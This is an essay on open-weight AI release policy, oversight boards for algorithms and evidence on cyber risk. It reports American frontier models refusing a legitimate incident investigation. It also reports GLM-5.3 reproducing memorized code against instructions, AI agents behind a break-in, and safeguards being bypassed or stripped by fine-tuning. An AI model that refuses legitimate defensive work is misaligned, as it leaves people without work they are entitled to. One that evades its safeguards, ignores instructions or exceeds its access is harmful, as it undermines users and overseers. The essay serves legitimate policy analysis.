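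OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. Before publishing them, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, because outsiders could do the same. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for misuse is a better test than checking whether the original version refuses dangerous requests.

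### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, a Beijing company known in China as Zhipu AI, normally publishes its models quickly. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become much better at exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had trained it to find flaws, but its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

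Z.ai gave selected launch partners access first and promised to widen the group by "a consistent and responsible process", Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Only verified users in a "trusted access" programme would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Meanwhile, the company would finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models.

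Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes an unusual condition in the licence. Companies that sell access to hosted models and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This lets Z.ai inspect a few very large cloud companies, but not an anonymous hacker running the model on a rented server. Axios notes that Z.ai had admitted it could not control how people used the weights once they were public.

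KIberblick concluded the day after the release that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved. Later evidence suggests the delay did little to improve the safeguards. *GLM-5.3* lists many benchmark scores but no findings from the safety review. When Fasano and colleagues tested the model in September, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from such a comparison. Nobody has published a matching test of GLM-5.3 from before the delay, so the safeguards may have been even weaker then and improved since.

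The delay was also too short for official testing to come before publication. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation finished assessing the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, three weeks after its release (CAISI, 2026). It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help agents develop cyberattacks. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights became available to download.

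Defenders may have benefited from early access, but two weeks is not long to find flaws, write repairs and install them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai disclosed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. That is a benefit, but the company published the list on the day it announced the delay, so its models had already found those flaws.

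The clearest result of Z.ai's delay was a precedent. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. If other developers copy Z.ai, pausing before release could become useful, provided the pauses grow long enough for outsiders to test the model and developers publish the findings.

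GLM-5.3 also ended an advantage that Anthropic had tried to give defenders. Fasano and colleagues describe the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start before attackers had anything similar. That head start lasted a little over four months. Anthropic could have restricted its own model for years without affecting what Z.ai published in August.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

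Dario Amodei had proposed a way around this problem less than three weeks before Z.ai's announcement. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and how well its behaviour matched what its developers intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

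Amodei wrote because American officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposes a ban, arguing that it would only protect American AI companies from competition and would do nothing about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a danger he considers the same whether or not the weights are public. He would address it with chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

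He agrees with much of the July letter that Nvidia and other companies signed. But he does not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccination campaign would take years even if everything went well.

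He wants rigorous testing to settle such questions, but it can settle only part of them. Examiners can find out whether a model helps a novice through the steps of making a pathogen, but whether defenders gain more also depends on how fast hospitals repair their software or factories make vaccines, which examiners can't learn by testing the model.

### Whether a test could amount to a ban

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, attacked the statement two days later on Techdirt, a technology policy site, under a headline that continues "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He expects much of the next generation of software to run on open-weight models, as much of the internet came to run on Linux. He argues that if the United States restricts them, developers will build on Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen instead. He also rejects the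 description of distillation as theft and points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

Anthropic has a clear commercial interest here, since customers who switch to a downloaded model stop paying for a closed one. Amodei denies that he wants to protect the business, and his proposal would also apply to Anthropic's models. But Anthropic can help its models pass the tests by filtering requests and closing accounts, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

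A more serious objection is that a test no open model could pass would amount to a ban. Whether Amodei's proposal has this fault depends on the pass mark, which he does not specify. If a regulator required that nobody could make a model help with a cyberattack by any means, a capable open-weight model would fail however careful its developer had been, because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. The regulator could instead remove the refusals first and measure the marginal risk, which is the harm a release would add beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Weak and moderately capable models could then pass, and any model that failed would fail because of its capabilities. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in a similar way before publishing the weights.

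The second test is fairer to open developers. It is still stricter for them than for closed ones, which seems justified because they can't withdraw a model if releasing it was a mistake. But once one company has published a dangerous model, another of the same strength adds little marginal risk, so the least cautious developer in the world lowers the standard for everyone else. After 28 August, an American company could have argued that releasing a model as strong as GLM-5.3 would change almost nothing. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work and would need China's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, which threaten China as much as anyone. Without China's agreement, mandatory tests would hold back American open-weight models while Chinese ones could still be downloaded, which is the outcome Masnick fears.

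## The case for independent public oversight of algorithmic systems

Amodei's tests would measure what a general-purpose model can do if misused, but they would not help a patient find out why a hospital's software ranked her as less urgent than another patient. Supporters of public oversight want an inspector for decisions like that one, and they think neither the developer nor the general public can do the job. The developer may lose money if it finds a serious fault, and the public, which would like to find it, does not have the developer's records. Even the disclosure Hibbard wanted, of what a system is for and how it works, would not include the patient's file.

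Bunnell (2021), in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, describes the same problem in public benefits. Private companies write many of the algorithms and sell them to government agencies. Because American courts protect trade secrets strongly and state open-records laws are weak, a program with basic flaws can stay in use without any regulator examining it. Outsiders can sometimes learn a good deal about an algorithm by experimenting with it, but only while the company allows it. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Comments from Researchers at Boston University and University of Chicago*, cite a study that found YouTube's recommendations typically led people away from reliable sources, especially people who took steps to protect their privacy. When the researchers tried to extend the work, YouTube blocked their automated tools.

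### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Lawmakers often choose a simpler solution, which is to require an official's approval for what the algorithm recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 such policy documents, from EU law to manuals for the risk scores that American judges use. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm. The strictest require human involvement to be "meaningful", as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition for important decisions.

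The vast majority of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, such as noticing when a prediction is wrong. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by citing a safeguard that doesn't work. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

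In a hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants could edit the scores that a biased program gave to job applicants. They showed both automation bias (accepting a machine's advice too readily) and selective adherence (following the advice when it fits one's own prejudices). On the whole, they reacted to the biased program much as people react to one that makes random mistakes. Participants with warmer feelings towards the applicants' group were more likely to notice and correct the bias, so an applicant's protection depended partly on who the reviewer was.

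The evidence is mixed. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that people sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it is more accurate than a human, and that nobody can yet say in general how reliable human overseers are. A well-trained nurse might do much better than Green expects, but she would still see only one patient at a time. If a program scores older women slightly too low, each score may look reasonable, and the fault will show up only when someone compares thousands of them.

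Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency used an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to write a report explaining why the algorithm suited the decision, with evidence that any human check it proposed would work. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report. Laux likes much of this proposal but warns that written justifications can suggest more certainty than exists. An agency can count avoidable deaths, but people disagree about what makes a score fair. The report and the public review also both come before the agency starts using the algorithm, and many faults appear only afterwards.

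### Shneiderman's National Algorithms Safety Board

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland best known for his work on interface design, proposed a national board for algorithms in the journal *PNAS* in November 2016. He was thinking of programs that help to fly aircraft, diagnose disease or set prices on stock markets, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*. His slides for a lecture the following May, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), divide the work into planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis, each taken from an existing institution.

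Planning oversight would come before the hospital used the program. Shneiderman compares it to a zoning board, which reviews the plans for a house before anyone builds it. An inspector later visits and issues a certificate of occupancy, as he explained in Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017). The hospital would submit a plan stating what the score was for, which records the vendor had trained the program on, and what nurses could do if they disagreed with the score. Reviewers would need access to all of this and the power to refuse permission. They might ask what the program actually predicts. If it predicts the cost of each patient's care, it will give low scores to people who have never been able to afford much care. The worry is realistic, since *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* cites evidence from 2019 of racial bias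 in an algorithm that a major US hospital system used to allocate specialised care.

Canada already requires federal agencies to complete a checklist on the likely effects of their algorithms, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. A transcript on openparliament.ca shows that Christian Sandvig, an American researcher who studies algorithms, told Canadian MPs he was sceptical of such assessments because a large share of the harms are impossible to foresee. He has a point, because a checklist covers only the harms that the people who wrote it thought of. Oversight at the planning stage can catch a badly chosen prediction target, but someone still has to monitor the system once it is used on patients.

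Shneiderman's model for continuous monitoring is the Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks while they operate. Van Loo's *Regulatory Monitors* traces routine inspection from the meat inspectors Congress sent into packing plants after Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle* to the agency Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, whose examiners visit mortgage servicers and payday lenders. Such inspectors don't need to suspect wrongdoing before they look. At the hospital, they could count each month how many patients with low scores ended up in intensive care within a day, then compare the rates by age, sex and race.

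Monitoring is also the best answer to the objection that algorithmic systems change after approval. The vendor may retrain the program, or a nearby clinic may close and leave the hospital with sicker patients. Canetti and colleagues want vendors to publish a plan for modifying a product and to confirm after every change that the whole system still meets its specification, since fixing one part may break another. Inspectors with regular access to the results could also notice changes the vendor had not planned.

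Such access creates its own privacy problem. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (2024), a Georgetown Law paper, calls for safeguards to stop investigators in unrelated criminal, immigration and national security cases from using the information inspectors collect. Without these safeguards, some patients might avoid the hospital.

Shneiderman's third form of oversight, retrospective analysis, is modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. If a patient with a low score died in the waiting room, investigators would need to know which version of the program was running, what the nurse had typed in, what score appeared and whether anyone had overruled it. They would also need subpoena power to get the vendor's test results. In 2017 Shneiderman complained that there was no standard for recording how an algorithm was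 used, and no good tool for finding a pattern in a billion lines of those records. GeekWire later reported that he wanted "a flight data recorder for every algorithm".

Vendors are likely to object that inspectors would expose their trade secrets. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, accepts in its principles (reprinted in American Scientist, 2017) that secrecy can justify restricting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". Secrecy is a good reason to hide a program from competitors, but not from an inspector with a duty of confidentiality. Canetti and colleagues think companies have often used secrecy as a pretext, and would make them prove that no workaround exists. One workaround is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a vendor prove something about its software without revealing the software. It suits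 precise claims, such as that the program never uses a patient's postcode, but nobody knows how to state "safe for sick children" precisely enough to prove it that way.

### How far the air-accident model carries over

Congress funds the NTSB separately from other agencies because the board often has to investigate their work. A board that examined a benefits office's software would need the same independence. It would also publish its evidence, as the NTSB does. According to the historian Galison, people can read the background documents for each NTSB case, which sometimes run to many thousands of pages and include flight data and interviews. Experts who doubt a finding can therefore check it. Just as airlines around the world learn from one crash, hundreds of hospitals that use the same triage program could learn from one report.

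The NTSB also has a partial solution to the shortage of expertise. It invites manufacturers and airlines to join an investigation as "parties", whose engineers work under its direction. NTSB and party investigators spent more than 100,000 hours investigating rudder problems on the Boeing 737, including 6,000 on rudder tests, according to a speech by the NTSB's Sweedler. An algorithm board could use a vendor's engineers in the same way. Those engineers would have a reason to prefer explanations that cleared the vendor, so the board would need enough skilled staff of its own to detect such bias.

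Many software contracts contain a "hold harmless" clause, under which the developer isn't responsible for failures. Shneiderman wants to get rid of these clauses and thinks existing liability law would then probably be adequate. But a vendor that can be sued has more reason to hide evidence, and so might be less helpful to investigators. Aviation law deals with this by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of suits for damages, while letting lawyers use the facts its investigators gather. A law creating an algorithm board could copy that rule.

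Investigators would also have to avoid blaming a single cause. Galison describes a recurring tension in accident reports between blaming people and blaming technology. French investigators found that Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and the startled crew put the aircraft into a stall. They could establish this because searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years after the crash. In the interview with Shneiderman, the presenter attributed the crash to an autopilot failure. The death in the waiting room might have a similar mix of causes, such as a faulty score, a crowded ward and a nurse who had learned to trust the program.

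The comparison with crash investigation is weakest when no visible event reveals the harm. The NTSB examined Tesla's driving software after a car owner died in a highway collision in 2016, and nobody needed statistics to know that something had gone wrong. When a program wrongly rejects loan applicants, each applicant gets a letter and may assume that her income was too low. The lender does not know about the mistake either, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

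One way to discover such errors is to override the program in some cases chosen at random. A lender could approve 100 rejected applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. If 85 from the first neighbourhood repaid and only 60 from the second, the program had probably been too strict with the first. The oversight board could decide in advance how large a gap would trigger an investigation. The lender will lose money on the loans that aren't repaid, but without such a test the board would have to wait for complaints from people who don't know they have been wronged.

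A board could not spend 100,000 hours on every suspicious gap, so it would have to investigate a few cases thoroughly and pass most complaints to someone else. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a US bill that follows a series of technology outages. Outages are among the easier failures to investigate because everyone knows when they began.

The NTSB is not a regulator and can only recommend changes. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*, reports that the NTSB judged 11 of 33 responses from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) unacceptable. The responses concerned safety around Washington's Reagan National Airport, where a collision killed 67 people in January 2025. One dispute was about requiring equipment that lets pilots see nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had already spent part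 of the summer urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing safety bills (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

An algorithm board could be in a weaker position than its counterpart in aviation, where the FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule. Many algorithmic systems have no equivalent regulator. Shneiderman left open whether his board's recommendations should be enforceable. At the least, a law could require the hospital or vendor to reply publicly by a deadline and give reasons for anything it refused to do.

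### Approval before sale, yearly audits or existing regulators

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a stricter model in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Tutt thinks complex algorithms resemble drugs. An engineer cannot predict everything a trained program will do from its code, just as a chemist cannot predict every side effect of a drug from its molecular structure. Harm from either may be spread across many people and hard to trace to its cause. He doubts that lawsuits and criminal penalties would be enough. He wants a specialist federal agency that could sort algorithms by risk, set standards, require disclosure, and keep the most dangerous kinds off the market until it approved them.

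Requiring approval before release prevents some harm that an investigator could only explain afterwards, but it also delays useful products. Shneiderman gave the example of airbags, which he said in 2017 saved about 2,500 lives a year, though early designs had killed about 100 children and others a year. An agency that rejected any product known to kill people would have kept airbags out of cars, while one that weighed deaths against lives saved might have approved them and required a better design.

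The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank that opposes precautionary rules for algorithms, credits America's success in the digital economy to light regulation and warns against copying the EU. This warning is reasonable for a program that recommends songs but much less convincing for emergency medicine, where patients cannot shop around. AIPGWG's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), written by a working group of AI researchers, raises the related worry that newcomers, unlike established companies, cannot afford the paperwork. It suggests that government and industry could jointly fund the necessary computing power and staff.

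Drugs are also a poor model for overseeing algorithms after approval, because a pill's formula stays the same. The FDA already reviews some medical software and can approve manufacturers' planned updates in advance. But a triage program can become less accurate without any update if the patients change, so Tutt's agency would need something like Shneiderman's monitors as well.

Shneiderman later helped develop an alternative that relies less on a new public body. He was second author, after Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University, of a 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by researchers from six countries. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* summarises their proposal. Companies would assess risks before harm occurred, keep detailed audit trails for investigators, and face enforcement of safety requirements. Audits would be annual, like those of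 company accounts, and courts and government agencies could make them compulsory. Insurers would add pressure by charging less for, say, self-driving cars with a documented safety record.

Falco and colleagues' plan could start sooner than a new agency, since auditors and insurers already exist. It works well for self-driving cars, because insurers pay for crashes, but poorly for loans, because a wrongly rejected applicant rarely has a claim that an insurer would have to pay. Courts may not fill this gap. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, all three people asked about regulating forensic algorithms wanted an independent oversight body, which one compared to the FDA. All three rejected the idea that the legal system could do the job, and one said it had "utterly failed" to regulate forensic science. Three interviews are weak evidence, but a court can act only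 when someone knows enough to bring a case.

The word "audit" also needs a definition before audits become compulsory. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that the term can mean anything from a company's assessment of itself to a rigorous independent review with access to the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes a bias audit, a narrow test for bias, from a regulatory inspection, which needs several methods to check whether a system complies with the rules. A triage program could pass a bias audit and still give dangerous scores to patients of every race.

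Canetti and colleagues would leave most oversight to existing regulators, such as those for banking and health, which already understand the organisations they supervise and have legal powers over them. A new expert agency would write general safety rules and lend its technical and legal staff to the other regulators. Shneiderman has moved partly towards this view. By 2019 he had suggested that his board could be a "SWAT team" of algorithm specialists who would join other agencies' investigations. In 2023 he asked whether the FDA or the Securities and Exchange Commission could take on the task, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety*.

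This arrangement makes good use of scarce expertise, since a few dozen specialists could serve many regulators. But it leaves gaps where no regulator has authority or where the regulator cannot demand records. The Georgetown paper therefore proposes giving existing agencies the power to require systems whose compliance they can check, and to punish companies and some executives who obstruct monitoring. Bunnell prefers that independent state and local agencies oversee the algorithms that state and local governments buy.

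| Design | When it would act | What it would mean for a triage program |
|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman's safety board | Before use, during use and after a failure | Reviewers examine the hospital's plan, monitors follow its results, and investigators report on deaths |
| Tutt's agency | Mainly before sale | If the agency rates it as high-risk, the vendor needs approval to sell it |
| Falco and colleagues' audits | Every year, with records for use after a failure | Auditors check it against safety requirements, and a good record may lower the insurance premium |
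| Existing regulators with an expert agency | Whenever the regulator's powers allow | The health regulator supervises it and borrows specialists from the expert agency |

### Overseeing the overseers

Overseers may also lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. Laux calls people whose judgement can alter the original decision, such as a nurse who uses a triage score, first-degree overseers. Auditors who check decisions later are second-degree overseers, because they can only correct them. Both kinds can fail, but he is particularly concerned that auditors will go easy on large technology companies in the hope of being hired again.

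Laux's remedy is to design institutions, as democracies do with elections and courts, on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He suggests six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. Justification would require a board to show that its inspectors can find faults, perhaps by giving them programs with known errors. Transparency and access to the courts would let a vendor or a patient challenge the board's findings.

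Some of the principles conflict. Periodical mandates would require a company to change auditors every few years, making it harder for the company and its auditor to become too friendly. But new auditors need time to understand a complicated system, and there may not be many qualified firms. Laux therefore recommends some rotation along with a minimum standard of competence. Collective decisions help if the members have different backgrounds, although a group can also become polarised or magnify its members' mistakes. He notes that the EU's draft AI Act required two people to confirm a match by certain biometric systems. Three would be better if the aim was to improve accuracy, because two people who disagree have no majority.

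The need to limit each institution's powers is a reason not to give all of these functions to one agency. If Tutt's regulator approved the triage program and a patient then died, the same officials would have to investigate whether their own approval was a mistake. The United States avoids this conflict in aviation by having the FAA certify aircraft and the NTSB investigate accidents.

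## Whether released weights help attackers more than defenders

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter expect strong open-weight models to help defenders, but Amodei thinks they are at least as likely to help attackers. During 2026, government testers, AI companies and security researchers published a good deal of evidence on this, most of it about hacking. There is less about biology, where a mistake could kill far more people.

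### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

A criminal can write a scam email with a downloaded model, but he could write much the same email with a free chatbot. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues therefore argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Their paper made this the standard test for open models.

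Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences, such as spam filters. The analyst then looks for evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different steps, which partly explained why the studies disagreed. They concluded that research could not yet measure the marginal risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

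The measured effect of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on what the release is compared with. Suppose a gang attacks 100 small companies. It would break into 10 of them with ordinary hacking tools, 14 with the best open-weight model already published, and 17 with a closed model reached through stolen accounts. With a newly released open-weight model, it would break into 18. If the companies also used the new model to repair their software, the gang would break into only 13.

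| What the gang would otherwise use | Break-ins without the release | Change if only the gang uses the new model | Change if the companies use it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 10 | +8 | +3 |
| The best model already published | 14 | +4 | −1 |
| A closed model, through stolen accounts | 17 | +1 | −4 |

An opponent of the release could correctly report that it adds eight break-ins, and its developer that it prevents four, if they compare it with different baselines. The sensible baseline is what the attacker would otherwise have used, which differs between attackers. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, thinks Anthropic's closed model Mythos would be much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but would add much less for a hostile state that may employ hundreds of hacking experts. Existing tools also keep improving. Axios' *China's AI advances collide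 with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the flaws Mythos finds without such a model.

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a growing danger. If each of four successive models allows two more break-ins than the last, no single increase looks serious, but the total increase is eight. An agency that relied on marginal risk would therefore also need to compare the risk from each new model with the risk at a fixed date in the past.

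### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that required an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

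The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag of the best open-weight model at four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

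AISI gives the network result less weight than the short tasks because it used only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks had no staff trying to stop the attack. On the other hand, the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may have slightly underestimated what those models can do.

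The open-weight models were cheaper to run. One attack run on a network, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), cost about $85 with either Opus model. AISI estimates that the same run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network. On short tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Defenders pay the same prices, so lower prices alone don't favour either side.

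In the United States, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, putting the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and scores how much control the model can gain from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Closed models improved so quickly in the spring of 2026 that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

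UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any program on the target. The best closed models gained that control for about half the flaws. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

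| Open-weight model | Tester | Comparison with closed models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Level with Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but weaker on a simulated network | 5 months on short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on networks | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Level with Opus 4.6 overall | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best closed models | Not given |

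AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Four months is enough to repair a website but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

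All these comparisons probably understate what a release gives an amateur. CAISI measured the closed models' ability with their outer safeguards switched off, including the filters that would stop an ordinary customer. Without GLM-5.2, an amateur would therefore have had only as much of Opus 4.6's ability as Anthropic's filters let through. A skilled criminal who can get around the filters gains less from open weights.

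### The claims about GLM-5.3

Z.ai published stronger results for GLM-5.3, whose weights it held back for two weeks in August 2026. By the company's figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported that it came behind both on ExploitBench. A model that only finds flaws is useful to defenders, who can then repair them, but an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's figures are therefore slightly more encouraging for defenders than the CyberGym score alone.

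A model's high score for finding software flaws may partly reflect memorized code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Irregular, a security research firm, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training, which could help it notice what had been altered. It repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when the researchers told it not to. Memorized code is much less useful for finding flaws that have been in a program from the start.

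Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks that each required a chain of dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, a result that memory does not explain. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the strongest performance Irregular has recorded from an openly available model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

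Anthropic published the most alarming assessment on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without help, and that its weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They also accepted that defenders could benefit. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that the two models produced 50 and 56 working attacks in 410 attempts.

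The research group Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it first among open-weight models on an index that combines several hacking tests, but level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the comparison is with the closed models of about February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building attacks and more ordinary at other hacking tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute agree that the model is a clear advance on earlier open-weight ones.

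eWeek reported that Z.ai achieved this advance by training the same underlying model further. That matters for marginal risk because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on their own copy. Testing a model as released therefore gives only a minimum for what attackers may eventually do with it. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, an interview with the security researcher Joshua Saxe, covers how states could train models such as GLM and Kimi into "billion-dollar cyber weapons".

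### What defenders gain from having the weights

Z.ai presents the more than 2,400 flaws its models have found, some about 40 years old, as proof that open models protect people. But reports of their severity differ. Axios reports that over 1,000 were critical or high, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 as medium to high. The difference matters to a volunteer deciding what to repair first. A flaw also stays dangerous until the software's maintainers repair it and users install the new version.

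Although these discoveries are good evidence that capable models help defenders, they are weak evidence that defenders need released weights. Z.ai found the flaws before it released GLM-5.3, and defenders working with Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview found over four times as many. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which it could do without publishing a model.

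The clearest example of released weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for the investigation after getting refusals from American frontier models.

The refusal is not surprising, because an investigator has to show the model hostile code and ask what it does, which looks much like a request from the code's author. CAISI's tests also suggest why GLM-5.2 was more useful. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a criminal purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop attack code without stating one. This permissiveness helped Hugging Face, but it would also help an attacker who did not reveal a criminal purpose.

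Hugging Face runs the main website for open-weight models, so it has an interest in telling this story. Its experience is still evidence that closed models can't meet every defender's needs. Structured access could reduce the problem, but a security team would have to enrol before the break-in or within hours of it, and a small charity with no security staff probably wouldn't have enrolled. Defenders who have downloaded a model's weights don't need to ask permission during an emergency, and they can keep confidential evidence on the victim's own machines.

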